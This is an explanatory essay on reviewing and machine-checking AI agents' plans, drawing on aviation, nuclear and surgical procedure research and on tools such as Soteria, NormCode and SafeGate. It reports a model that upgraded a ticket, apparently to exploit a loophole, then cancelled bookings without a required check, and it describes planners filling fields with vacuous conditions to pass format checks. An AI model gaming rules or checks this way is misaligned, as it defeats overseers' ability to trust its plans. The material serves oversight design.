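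Removing unnecessary items is an improvement, but it doesn't make the remaining ones better written. The airline's biggest changes were to when crews did things. *The Perils of Multitasking* (Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi, 2009) explains why timing matters so much. Flight manuals present the crew's work as a fixed sequence, but on real flights, radio calls, weather and route changes keep interrupting it. When pilots postpone a task, they lose the cues that normally remind them to do it.

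In February 2009, for example, a crew leaving Birmingham in England had to postpone setting the flaps because of slush. They concentrated on remembering the flaps, and did, but forgot to set the stabiliser trim. They abandoned the take-off at 155 knots when the nose would not lift. A more precisely worded trim step would probably not have helped them.

Loukopoulos and colleagues also mention an airline that reviewed all its normal cockpit procedures after seeing their early findings. They report a "substantial decrease in error rates" but give no figures. This may be the same airline again, so the three accounts shouldn't be counted as separate successes.

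If the airline's improvement came mainly from interrupting pilots less, much of it may not carry over to AI agents, which don't have to fly an aircraft while they work through a plan.

### A redesigned go-around

*Evaluating process-based and crew-centred approaches to procedure design in aviation* (Schmidt, Kourdali and Nixon, 2021) compared two procedures for a go-around in an Airbus A320. In the manufacturer's version, the pilot flying the aircraft orders each change to the flaps and landing gear, and the monitoring pilot makes the change and confirms it.

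In the redesigned version, the monitoring pilot makes these changes without waiting for an order, then reports them. The first flap change comes later, which leaves more time to watch the flight path. If air traffic control assigns a new route, the monitoring pilot may enter it before dealing with the flaps and gear.

Three crews of two flew three scenarios with both the manufacturer's procedure and the redesigned one in a full-flight simulator at the German Aerospace Centre. Schmidt and colleagues varied the order of the scenarios and procedures to reduce the effect of practice. In the hardest scenario, the crew received a new heading and a much lower altitude limit just as the go-around began. With the manufacturer's procedure, two of the three crews flew the wrong heading because they had set the autopilot incorrectly. With the redesigned procedure, crews deviated only slightly from the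 new heading.

The pilots also rated their workload from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest. Ratings of 7 or more, which meant the workload was not tolerable although the pilot could still finish the task, fell from 13% to 7%. Ratings of 1 to 3, the satisfactory range, rose from 65% to 73%. The advantage was clear only in the hardest scenario.

But the redesign also weakened a check. With both procedures, every crew retracted the flaps too early in at least one scenario. In the manufacturer's version, the exchange between the pilots quickly revealed the mistake. In the new version, flying pilots could call "hold flaps", but none did. Two monitoring pilots also reordered tasks beyond the groups the new procedure allowed, and pilots said this made the monitoring pilots' actions hard to predict.

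Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that six pilots are too few to generalise from statistically. The pilots were also experienced on the A320, so they probably knew the manufacturer's procedure better, which may have put the new one at a disadvantage. The weaker cross-check is still a useful warning for AI plans. Letting the agent reopen the shop without Hold 1 would save time, but it would remove the point where the database administrator might notice missing orders.

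### Faults at 29 nuclear plants

The nuclear industry widely adopted writing rules, but the rules did not guarantee good procedures. In 1989, seven years after recommending writer's guides, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Lessons Learned From the Special Inspection Program for Emergency Operating Procedures* (NUREG-1358). The commission's inspectors had examined 29 commercial plants and found that their emergency procedures still had many problems.

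According to Ostrom and colleagues, most of these problems came from the writer's guides, the way plants produced the procedures, verification and validation, and training. The guides had several weaknesses:

- Guidance for some types of step was vague or missing.
- The plant had written the guide after the procedures it was supposed to govern.
- The guide set no standards for readability.
- It applied human factors principles inconsistently.
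- Its authors had consulted few of the people who would use the procedures.

Some plants had checked their procedures incorrectly, and others had skipped verification and validation altogether. Simpler failures included photocopies that were incomplete or hard to read.

These findings show that a plant can have a writer's guide on file and still have poor procedures. A company could make the same mistake by letting an agent write its plan freely and then asking it to rearrange the text under headings such as "Preconditions" and "Hold points". The plan would look as if it followed the rules, even if the agent had never worked out what must be true before each step. The findings don't show that writer's guides are useless. The inspectors looked for faults in procedures and in how plants had produced them, but they did not compare operators' errors with and without a guide, so plants without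 guides might have done worse.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in 101

Hospitals provide a clearer test of whether a format works by itself, because many of them have introduced similar checklists in different ways. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Staff go through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

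*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison for 101 hospitals, using the three months before and three months after each one adopted a checklist.

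| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Deaths fell by nearly half in the eight hospitals. In Ontario they fell by about 8%, which was not statistically significant, and complications hardly changed.

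One explanation is that many Ontario teams filled in the checklist without paying attention to its items. The province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist, which gave them a reason to fill it in regardless. In the eight-hospital study, local teams taught staff how to use it, so the staff may have taken it more seriously.

The eight-hospital study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, and the staff knew that researchers were collecting data. The training and extra attention might have improved care even with a different checklist, or with none.

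The hospitals also differed in how much they could improve. Before the checklist, the death rate in the eight hospitals, some of which were in poor countries, was about twice the rate in Ontario. A reminder to give antibiotics achieves little where staff already give them reliably.

The Ontario result is consistent with a modest benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the data fit a true reduction of 10% but not one of 50%.

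The two studies don't show which explanation is right, and several may be partly true. But since the lists were similar, the difference in results probably comes more from the hospitals and how they introduced the list than from its layout. The same could happen if a company requires its reviewers to complete a hazard form for every AI plan, and a high completion rate would show only that they had filled in the form.

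*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports, from thousands of observed flights, that airline crews who knowingly skip procedures are two to three times more likely to make other, unintentional errors or mismanage threats. This is only a correlation. Skipping procedures may lead to further errors, but careless crews may also be more prone to both, and crews may skip more procedures when a flight is already going badly.

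Antonsen, Almklov and Fenstad (2008) examined a successful effort to get workers to follow procedures, in a study listed in Barshi and colleagues' bibliography of research on procedures. They attribute the success partly to keeping the procedures few and simple, but more to involving workers broadly and directly in introducing them. Someone approving an agent's plan usually isn't involved in this way, because the agent presents a finished document.

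### Experiments on wording and layout

Testing whether the writing itself makes a difference requires keeping the task, the training and the order of work the same and changing only the text. Few studies have done this. The experiments with nurses and telephone users come closest, but their participants followed instructions for short tasks. Swain and Guttmann estimated that check-off boxes, a feature of layout, cut omissions by about two-thirds, but their estimate rests largely on expert judgement.

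An experiment by Barshi and Healy (1993) isolated one feature of layout, the order of items. According to its abstract in the bibliography by Barshi and colleagues, participants proofread sets of multiplication problems for wrong operations, a task meant to resemble running a checklist. The operations came in the same order in every set for some participants and in a varying order for others. Participants detected significantly more errors when the order varied. Alerts that interrupted the routine also improved detection when the order was fixed.

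This result counts against giving all AI plans the same format. The participants were looking for faults in a text, which is closer to a reviewer's task than to a pilot's, and a constant order made them worse at it. A reviewer might start to skim the preconditions by the twentieth plan in the same format.

However, multiplication problems are far simpler than plans. A fixed layout also lets reviewers know where to look for a missing item, which the participants didn't need to know. Reviewers might keep this benefit if the layout stayed fixed but they checked its parts in a different order, for instance by starting some reviews at the last step. This experiment doesn't show whether that would work for plans.

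### Following a plan and finding its faults

The airline and simulator studies measured how well people carried out procedures, and the surgical studies measured what happened to patients. None measured whether a reviewer could find a dangerous step in advance.

Studies of how procedures are carried out usually define an error as a departure from the text, which treats the text as correct. But a plan under review may itself be wrong. If an agent carried out the earlier step "Delete disk volume vol-A1" exactly as written, such a study would record no error, even though the step destroys the backup. Clear writing might even make this outcome more likely, because an agent might stop to ask about an ambiguous step.

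To test review directly, experimenters would give people plans that contain known hazards, with some plans written as procedures and others in ordinary prose. They would count the hazards found and the false alarms, and measure the time taken. Both versions would need to contain the same facts, because otherwise the procedures could do better just by including more information. Experiments with reviewers of AI plans, which a later section covers, are therefore more relevant here than studies of pilots or surgeons.

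The inspections of the 29 nuclear plants are a partial exception, because the inspectors found faults in written procedures and in how plants had prepared them. But the findings that Ostrom and colleagues list don't cover how many faults the inspectors missed, or whether procedures that followed the rules were easier to inspect.

Specialists in both industries also hesitate to judge a procedure only by reading it. Barshi and colleagues think it is very hard to predict how equipment, people and operating conditions will interact, so they want other pilots to try a new procedure in a simulator and then on real flights. At the Idaho reactor, operators discussed drafts around a table, but the team relied mainly on simulator scenarios and walking through the steps at the equipment.

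A company could similarly rehearse its database move on test servers. It might learn that copying the data takes 90 minutes, when the shop can close for only an hour. It would probably not learn that the billing system still reads from A, unless someone had thought to connect a copy of that system to the test servers.

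## Producing AI plans in procedure form and checking them by machine

Rehearsing a database move takes test servers and several hours. A program can check the plan for some faults without running any step, but only in the parts it can interpret. It can interpret very little of a plan written in ordinary prose and much more of one written in formal code, but the head of billing, who has to release Hold 2, probably can't read code.

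Engineers faced this trade-off before AI agents existed. NASA designed its Procedure Representation Language, a format for human spaceflight, to let flight controllers read a procedure and software carry it out.

### One step in three formats

Step 5 of the revised database plan points the network name orders-db at server B if A, B and the test database contain the same number of orders. An agent could write this step as a form, in a language partway between prose and code, or as a small program.

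#### A template with fixed fields

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | 5 |
| Action | Point orders-db at B. |
| Inputs | Order counts for A and the test database (from step 3) and for B (from step 4) |
| What must be true first | The three counts are equal. |
| Verification | The application's machine finds B's address under orders-db. |
| Validation | The test order in step 6 appears on B. |
| If it fails | Point orders-db at A, reopen the shop there and submit a new plan. |
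| Can it be undone? | Yes, until the shop reopens in step 7. |

In *Generating Structured Plan Representation of Procedures with LLMs*, Garg, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the bank JP Morgan used a language model to convert written procedures into records of this kind. Each record lists a step's name, description, inputs, outputs and category, along with the earlier steps it depends on. Software then checks that each step produces what other steps expect from it. In the database plan, the software would report a fault if step 4 didn't list an order count among its outputs.

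Anyone who can read a plan in prose can read this form. Software can also check it for empty fields and for server names that aren't in the company's inventory. But software can't judge the wording of an entry, so it would accept "The counts look similar" as well as "The three counts are equal."

#### A semi-formal language

Guan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NormCode*, describe a language in which the structure is formal but the content can stay in ordinary words. In its draft format, step 5 might look like this:

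```
<- orders-db points at B
    <= point orders-db at B if the three order counts are equal
    <- order count for A
    <- order count for B
    <- order count for the test database
```

`<=` marks an operation and `<-` marks a piece of information. Indented lines list what the agent needs to produce the line above them. A compiler, a program that translates between formats, turns this draft into a stricter version that numbers every step. It also produces a plain English version for people who don't know the notation.

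The compiler checks that it can parse every line, that each step has a unique number and a recognised type, and that the data the plan starts from has a source. Guan and colleagues write that compilation "validates structure, not intent". It doesn't even detect two steps that are each waiting for the other, so the program that runs the plan has to do so.

NormCode helps a reviewer mainly by giving each step only the inputs listed under it. If the draft above listed only the counts for A and B, the reviewer would know that the trial restore wasn't used in the decision. An ordinary agent can draw on everything it has read so far, so a reviewer can't tell from its plan which facts it will use. But the input list doesn't limit what a step changes, and a script run by the step could still alter something that isn't in the plan.

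Guan and colleagues tested NormCode with two demonstrations. In one, they wrote the compiler's own work as a plan of about 50 steps and ran it successfully. In the other, a plan of about 25 steps added numbers of up to 150 digits without an error. Ordinary Python code did the arithmetic, so the perfect score is weak evidence about plans in general. Nobody has tested whether reviewers find more faults in the plain-English version than in a normal plan. NormCode is also long. Guan and colleagues estimate that a three-step task needs about 30 lines of it, compared with 10 lines of Python.

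#### A formal plan language

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, have the planner write its plan as a small program. The relevant part of the database plan would be roughly:

```
@state
def COMPARE_COUNTS():
    if count_A == count_B and count_A == count_test:
        goto(POINT_NAME)
    else:
        goto(RETURN_TO_A)

@state
def POINT_NAME():
    reply = call(Set-Name, "orders-db", "B")
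    goto(TEST_ORDER)
```

Each block is a stage of the plan, and each route out of a stage can include at most one action. The language therefore enforces the rule of one action per step, although a single action can still be a script that makes fifty deletions. Every tool the agent can call, such as Set-Name, has a contract that specifies what must be true before the call and what will be true after it.

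Soteria rejects plans that contain loops, so the planner can't write "copy again and start again", the instruction used in the three ordered questions about the copy. It has to write the second attempt as separate stages. This makes the plan longer but prevents anyone from approving unlimited retries by accident.

| Format | Who can read it | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Anyone involved in the work | Empty fields, unknown names, and inputs that no earlier step produces |
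| NormCode | Anyone, in the plain-English version; trained users, in the formal one | The structure of the plan and the source of its starting data |
| Soteria | Programmers | Whether each call meets its contract, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path obeys the written rules |

A company can combine these formats by having the agent write the formal version and a program generate the template from it, so that the reviewer and the software check the same plan. The program should not be a language model, which might describe the plan wrongly.

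### Tracking the state through a plan

The most basic check of a plan's content follows the state of the system from step to step. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. For each action *a*, someone lists the facts it needs, pre(*a*), the facts it makes false, del(*a*), and the facts it makes true, add(*a*). The action can go ahead in state *s* only if *s* contains every fact it needs:

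pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*

The new state is the old one without the deleted facts and with the added ones:

new *s* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

The software starts from the current state and checks each action in turn. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) calls a plan executable if every action can be carried out in the state left by the earlier ones. The plan is valid if it also ends in a state that meets the goal.

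The nine-step database plan fails this check. At the start, the shop accepts orders, orders-db points at A, and A holds the database. The table lists the facts relevant to the fault.

| Step | Needs | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Close the shop to new orders | Shop accepts orders | Shop accepts orders | Shop is closed |
| 4. Copy the database to B | Database on A; shop is closed | – | Matching copy on B |
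| 5. Point orders-db at B | Matching copy on B | orders-db points at A | orders-db points at B |
| 6. Place a test order | Shop accepts orders; orders-db points at B | – | Test order on B |

Before step 6, orders-db points at B, but step 1 deleted the fact that the shop accepts orders, so the agent can't place its test order. It would discover this in the middle of the night and might reopen the shop so that the order goes through. Customers could then start ordering before the database administrator had released Hold 1.

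The fix is to record separately whether the shop is open to customers and whether it is open to the test account. Step 1 should close it to customers but leave it open to the test account.

The check also finds a fault in step 7, which requires that the order application have no open connection to A. The application starts the night connected to A, and no step disconnects it. Step 5 affects only new connections. The planner could fix this by adding a step after step 5 to restart the application.

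The software can find the fault in step 6 only if someone has recorded that placing an order requires a shop that accepts orders. The plan doesn't mention this; its precondition for step 6 covers only payments and deliveries. The company should therefore keep its own description of what each tool requires and changes, rather than rely on the planner's preconditions.

Branches make the tracking harder because the software has to follow every path without knowing the readings in advance. Soteria therefore uses formulas instead of definite facts. For example, before the procedure compares the order counts, Soteria treats each count as an unknown number. On the branch to POINT_NAME, it adds the fact that all three counts are equal. Where two branches meet again, it keeps both possibilities.

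### Conditions for the whole plan

Software can also check conditions that apply to many steps or to the whole plan. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, collect these in a task safety contract, which has three types of condition:

- An invariant must be true in every state, like the earlier condition that every order is in at least one database or backup that the agent isn't changing.
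- A guard must be true just before a certain type of action. Before the agent deletes a database on B, for example, it must be true that the shop has never reopened on B.
- An abort condition describes a danger and must never be true. One example is that A and B are both accepting customers' orders.

For a robot, the software tracks where the robot is, what it is holding, which objects are hot or sharp, and how close people are. It tests the invariants and abort conditions in every state, and tests each guard in the state before the action it covers. If a condition fails, the software reports the step, the action and the condition so the planner can try to repair the plan. After a set number of failed repairs, the software rejects the task.

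In a check before execution, an abort condition is equivalent to a negated invariant. Both are limited because the software can predict only changes that the plan's own steps cause. For example, it can't predict that a customer will place an order on A during the copy, because no step in the database plan causes that. Only a monitor that runs while the agent works could detect the order.

#### What the robot tests measured

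Obi and colleagues built the contracts into a larger system called SafeGate. Before there is a plan, SafeGate uses a language model to check the user's command for hazards, then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or ask the user for more information. The contracts come from a library of hazard templates based on a safety standard for personal care robots.

On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones. Two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o on its own authorised none of them, but it authorised only 51.8% of the safe ones. SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask for more information. It did so in 28.3% of these cases, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o.

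These figures all concern the decision about the command. Obi and colleagues tested the contracts themselves only on a physical robot. They report that the invariants were useful, but they did not count the faults the contracts found or missed. The idea seems sound, but there is no evidence yet of how well it works on plans.

### How Soteria rejects a cancellation plan

Some rules depend on what the agent has already done, as well as on the current state. In one example from He and colleagues, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The airline requires the agent to check first that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. The planner's plan looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if that was within 24 hours. The plan is tidy and has a branch for refusing the request, but it leaves out the check for flown flights.

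A test of the cancellation tool's own precondition might not catch this. The airline's system doesn't enforce the rule and would cancel the reservation anyway. Soteria therefore has a separate rule, which in words is:

> For every call that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call that checks the same reservation for flown flights and finds none.

As the software follows each path through the plan, it logs the calls on that path. The log for the path that ends in a cancellation contains one cancellation and no check for flown flights. That path breaks the rule, so Soteria rejects the plan before the agent has called any tool. It reports the failed rule to the planner, which had up to eight retries in the main tests.

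Without the words "the same reservation", a check on another customer's booking would satisfy the rule. A similar rule for databases could require a successful trial restore of a disk's backup before any deletion of that disk.

#### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks involving files, documents and the command line. They counted a task as a success only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria succeeded on 88.0% of the airline tasks, compared with 56.0% for the best of four alternatives. On the retail tasks it succeeded on 90.4%, compared with 46.5%.

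Soteria did much worse on the file and command-line tasks, which are the most like a database move. With Opus, it succeeded on 18.6% of them, compared with 11.6% for the best alternative. Without safeguards, Opus finished 30.2% of these tasks if violations are ignored.

With Soteria, no agent broke a rule on any task. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Soteria also has a monitor that blocks any call that would break a rule, and the researchers scored the agents with the same rules. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. A separate test on the airline tasks shows how much the check of the plan contributed:

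| Set-up | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Checked plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Checked plan built from prepared parts | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Checking the plan prevented only three violations with either model, and the monitor prevented nearly all the rest. The agent could depart from its plan, so even a sound plan didn't rule out violations. Some plans were also carried out without passing every check.

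The gain in success rate is uncertain too, at least for the smaller models. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, one of the alternatives, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### How well models write structured plans

The easiest version of the task is to put an existing procedure into a fixed format. Garg and colleagues found that when they gave GPT-4 a long procedure whole, it kept the main points but lost details, so they had it divide the procedure into segments first. In their example of a corn casserole recipe, a plan in a standard business notation mentions mixing the corn but omits the crackers, egg, butter and pepper. Another plan, written without a template, adds an instruction to preheat the oven. That addition might help a cook, but an extra step in an agent's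 plan could be a deletion that nobody requested.

Software can check that the converted steps connect, but it can't easily detect when a detail from the original has been left out. Garg and colleagues use a language model to compare the converted steps with the original.

Writing a procedure from scratch is harder. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) collected 351,000 how-to procedures from web pages and set aside 7,000 for testing. A model receives a goal, a list of resources and the required number of steps, and writes a procedure. A second model compares this procedure with the original and looks for any critical failure, meaning one that would prevent the user from reaching the goal or make the instructions unusable.

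Qwen3-8B, a small open model, produced procedures without a critical failure 38.5% of the time, and 48.6% of the time after training on this task. Closed models did noticeably better than open ones. Every model did worse on procedures with more steps. The scores are approximate, because the judging model agreed with the majority of human annotators in only 80.5% of cases.

Chang and colleagues describe failures that procedure writers would recognize. Models left out necessary actions, omitted times and quantities, gave wrong values, or contradicted an earlier step. In a procedure for selling a share of an apartment, one model left out the 30-day period in which the other owners may offer to buy it, although the remaining steps were clear and in a sensible order.

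They also tracked several models during training. Errors of form, such as repeated steps or the wrong number of steps, fell early and then levelled off, while the procedures kept becoming more correct. A model can therefore learn the form of a procedure long before it can write a good one, so correct formatting is very weak evidence to a reviewer that the content is right.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used the state-tracking check to test a model's planning. They wrote 50 tasks in plain language, ten of them impossible, and gave each a hidden formal version that software could check. In one group of tasks, the model had to assign traffic to servers without exceeding their capacity.

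The best set-up, GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%). Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions were false when the plan reached it. Such plans made up 89% of the failures, so the state-tracking check would have caught most of them.

Models did worse when they chose each action as they went. The best agent solved 40% of the tasks this way, even though the call limit would have allowed it to write a whole plan first and then follow it. This gives some support to having agents plan before they act. Asking a second copy of the model to criticise each action did not help.

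The models also rarely noticed that a task was impossible, doing so in 32 of 360 attempts. If B's disk were too small for the orders database, a similar model would probably have written a plan for the move anyway.

The study covers only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. These old models don't reason at length before answering, and current ones would probably score higher. Soteria provides some evidence about a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. With prepared parts for common tasks such as cancellations, the model eventually wrote a plan that passed every check in 65 of 68 cases, but only 48.5% of its plans passed on the first attempt. Without the prepared parts, 38 of 60 plans eventually passed. A company that often moves databases could similarly prepare a checked backup-and-restore procedure for its agents to reuse.

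### Fields filled without content

A planner that must fill in every field, or can retry until its plan passes, may produce entries that meet the format requirements but provide no protection. Software and reviewers can test for three common kinds of these entries.

#### A precondition that is always true

Suppose the planner gives step 5 the precondition "B contains zero or more orders." Every server would meet it. If a condition is written formally, software can search for a possible state in which it is false. If there is no such state, the condition is empty. The search has to ignore the plan's earlier steps. In a good plan, those steps make each precondition true, so if the search took them into account, every sound precondition would look empty.

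The condition "B is switched on" passes this test, because a server can be off, but it doesn't check the copy. To find such a condition, the reviewer can have the software delete step 4, the step that makes the copy, and check the plan again. If step 5 still passes, none of its preconditions depend on the copy. With a prose template, the reviewer can ask the planner what reading would make the condition false.

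#### A verification that repeats the command

The planner might write, "Send the name change again and confirm that the reply is 'change accepted'." This confirms only that the name service accepts commands. A verification step can be tested by replacing the real tool on a test server with a dummy that replies "change accepted" but changes nothing. If the step still passes, it doesn't check whether the name changed.

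Software can do part of this test from the plan alone. Soteria records which tool each value came from, so a company could require that the value being compared come from a lookup tool rather than the reply to the command. A second rule could require a lookup after the change. But the record doesn't distinguish between two calls to the same tool, so a plan could satisfy both rules and still compare a value from a lookup made before the change.

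The result of the lookup also has to affect what the agent does next. One of Soteria's rules for file tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A plan could satisfy this rule and still continue in the same way regardless of what the file contained. The software should therefore check that at least one possible result would send the agent to a different step.

#### A branch that can never be reached

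Suppose the planner writes:

> IF B has at least as many orders as A, THEN point orders-db at B.  
> OTHERWISE, IF B has the same number of orders as A AND the backup can't be restored, THEN make a new backup.

If *a* and *b* are the numbers of orders on A and B, the agent reaches the second line only when *b* < *a*, but that line applies only when *b* = *a*. Both conditions can't be true at once, so the agent will never make a new backup. When the counts are equal and the backup is faulty, the agent will switch to B with no usable backup.

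Soteria tests for this by checking, for each stage of the plan, whether any values could bring the agent there. It rejects the plan if a stage can't be reached. It also tests that the agent always has a branch to take, which catches missing rows in a truth table. In this example, the agent has no instruction when B has fewer orders than A.

A planner could pass both tests without fixing the problem. It could replace the second line with "OTHERWISE, stop". Every branch would then be reachable and every pair of numbers would have an instruction, but the agent could still switch to B with a faulty backup. The software would flag the plan only if it also had a rule that the agent may not switch until a trial restore has worked.

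### Rules that nobody wrote

Software can check a plan only against rules that someone has written down. In an earlier version of the database plan, the agent stored the backup on disk volume vol-A1 and later deleted that volume. If the company's only relevant rule is that a backup must exist before the agent deletes the original database, the plan passes, because a backup does exist at that point.

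The invariant that every order must survive somewhere would catch this fault only if the deletion tool's description says that deleting a volume destroys everything on it, including backups. Soteria assumes that tool descriptions are accurate. Its monitor stops the agent if a tool's result contradicts them, but the volume may already have been deleted by then.

A rule can also have a loophole. In one airline task run without safeguards, GPT-5.4-mini had to cancel two reservations. It upgraded one to business class, apparently to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled both without checking for flown flights, and received full credit on the benchmark. The rule about flown flights would have blocked the cancellations. But the two cancellation rules that He and colleagues list accept any business-class reservation, so an agent could satisfy both by upgrading the ticket, looking up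 the reservation again and finding no flown flights.

SafeGate partly addresses missing rules by prompting the user to add a template when its language model detects a hazard that isn't in the library. This doesn't help when the model misses the hazard.

He and colleagues needed only a few hours to write each of their three sets of rules, which contain 24, 33 and 41 rules, and they could reuse each set for every task of the same kind. A company could likewise reuse its rules about deleting disks or changing network names, but it would have to write new rules for each particular job, such as which programs still need server A. The planner shouldn't write these job-specific rules alone, because a planner that has no information about the billing system will leave it out of both the plan and the rules.

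The software should also list, in plain language, the rules it checked. From "All checks passed" alone, a reviewer could not spot a gap such as the missing rule about privacy.

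## Reviewing a formatted plan for hazards

Software can report which written rules a plan obeys, but a person or another AI system still has to look for hazards that no rule covers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that checking a plan before execution makes it possible to reject the plan before it causes irreversible effects, but this requires the complete plan, and a check while the agent is working can't cover actions it hasn't chosen yet.

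### The order of the review

A reviewer could work through a plan in five stages:

1. Check the form. Every step should have an action, an object, preconditions, a check and an instruction for failure. Software can do most of this in seconds, and the reviewer can return an incomplete plan without reading further.
2. Check the facts that the planner took for granted, such as whether disk volume vol-C1 exists and what is on server B today. The reviewer should look these up on the servers.
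3. Question each step by asking how it could go wrong.
4. Question the sequence as a whole, looking for steps that are harmless alone but harmful together.
5. Decide whether to approve the plan, return it for changes or refuse it.

Reviewers check the facts before answering the questions because a wrong fact makes the answers useless. They check the individual steps before the sequence for the same reason that Barshi and colleagues, working on cockpit procedures, examine each task's steps for conflicts before examining the tasks together. Combining two sound procedures can create conflicts that neither had alone.

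The worksheet from Barshi and colleagues has time running down the page and separate columns for the captain and the first officer. For the database plan, the columns could be for the agent, the customers and the database administrator. Barshi and colleagues advise starting with the smallest actions, because it is easier to merge rows later than to discover that they were too coarse.

At the last stage, the reviewer should return the plan if any question about an irreversible step remains unanswered. Approval should apply only to the exact version the reviewer read. If the planner changes a step, the reviewer has to question that step and the sequence again, because a correction can introduce a new fault.

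### What reading can't settle

Nuclear plants test their emergency procedures in several ways besides reading them. In *Review Procedures for the Evaluation of Procedures Generation Packages* (1985), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained which methods it expected plants to combine. In a desk review, someone reads the procedure. In a team review, operators and specialists discuss it. In a walk-through, operators go through the steps in the control room, and in a simulator exercise they try them on a simulated plant.

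| What the plant has to establish | Desk review | Team review | Walk-through | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The procedure is technically correct | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| It follows the writer's guide | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| It matches the equipment | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operators can follow it without confusion | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It suits the number and training of the staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
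| It will work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The NRC also expected computer modelling to check a procedure's technical correctness. It did not list desk review among the methods for checking a procedure against the equipment. Similarly, someone who only reads the database plan can't tell whether vol-C1 is the right volume.

Reviewers can apply some version of all four methods to an AI plan. The desk review is the reading in stages 3 and 4. For a team review, the database administrator and the heads of billing and the web shop could discuss the plan for half an hour.

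A walk-through takes little effort for software. The reviewer uses a read-only account to look up every server, volume and database in the plan. The reviewer can also run the plan's checks in advance. Most of them should fail, because the agent hasn't done the work yet. If a check that orders-db points at B passes on Friday, either the check is faulty or someone has already changed the name.

A dry run on copies of the servers is the equivalent of a simulator. The NRC wanted test scenarios to include several failures, both at once and one after another. In a dry run, the company could disconnect server C during the trial restore and then have nobody answer at Hold 1. The copies need their own network, because otherwise step 5 of the dry run could redirect the real shop.

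The NRC accepted that no simulator would test every part of a procedure, and asked plants to test the rest another way. At sites with several reactors, it wanted walk-throughs repeated for each reactor whose equipment differed. The company should also list how its test servers differ from the real ones. The test servers probably have no customers and no link to the payment company, so the team review has to cover the parts of the plan that involve either.

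The NRC also considered a sound process for writing procedures more important than a one-time review, which can't ensure that later revisions are sound. A company whose agents submit many plans could record the faults reviewers find and use them to correct the planner's instructions. Otherwise, reviewers may have to find the same faults repeatedly.

### Six questions for each step

The questions in stage 3 can be modeled on HAZOP (hazard and operability study). According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), the method dates from the 1970s and is widespread in the process industries. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of a system to prompt ideas about how it could deviate from the design. For each deviation, the team records the possible causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards.

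Guide words have fixed meanings. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), "no" means the intended thing doesn't happen at all, and "early" means it happens before the intended time. The six questions below adapt guide words to the fields of a plan. The last column gives the answers for step 4, in which the agent copies the orders database from A to B.

| Field | Question | Answer for step 4 |
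|---|---|---|
| What must be true first | What if the precondition is false? | B already has a database with the same name, and the copy could overwrite it. The agent has to stop. |
| Action | What if the agent leaves it out? | B has no orders. The comparison before step 5 reveals this. |
| Place in the sequence | What if the agent does it too early? | Orders are still arriving on A. The order counts should differ. |
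| Object | What if the agent does it to the wrong object? | If the agent swaps A and B, it could overwrite the original with an empty database. |
| Verification and validation | What if the check passes although the step has failed? | The order counts match, but the refunds, which are in another table, are missing. |
| If it fails | What if no branch applies? | The copy neither finishes nor reports an error. The 2:40 a.m. limit covers this. |

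Four of the answers name an existing safeguard, so they need no change. The other two are hazards, which the planner can deal with by giving the agent read-only access to the database on A during the copy and by comparing every table, not just the orders.

The choice of six questions is a judgement. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns that results become questionable when there are too many or too few guide words, and that no systematic method exists for adapting them to a new field. For example, the list doesn't include "What if the agent does it twice?" For step 4, the question about preconditions covers repetition, because B already has a database with the same name after the first copy. Another step might need the question asked separately.

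### Reviewing the five-line plan

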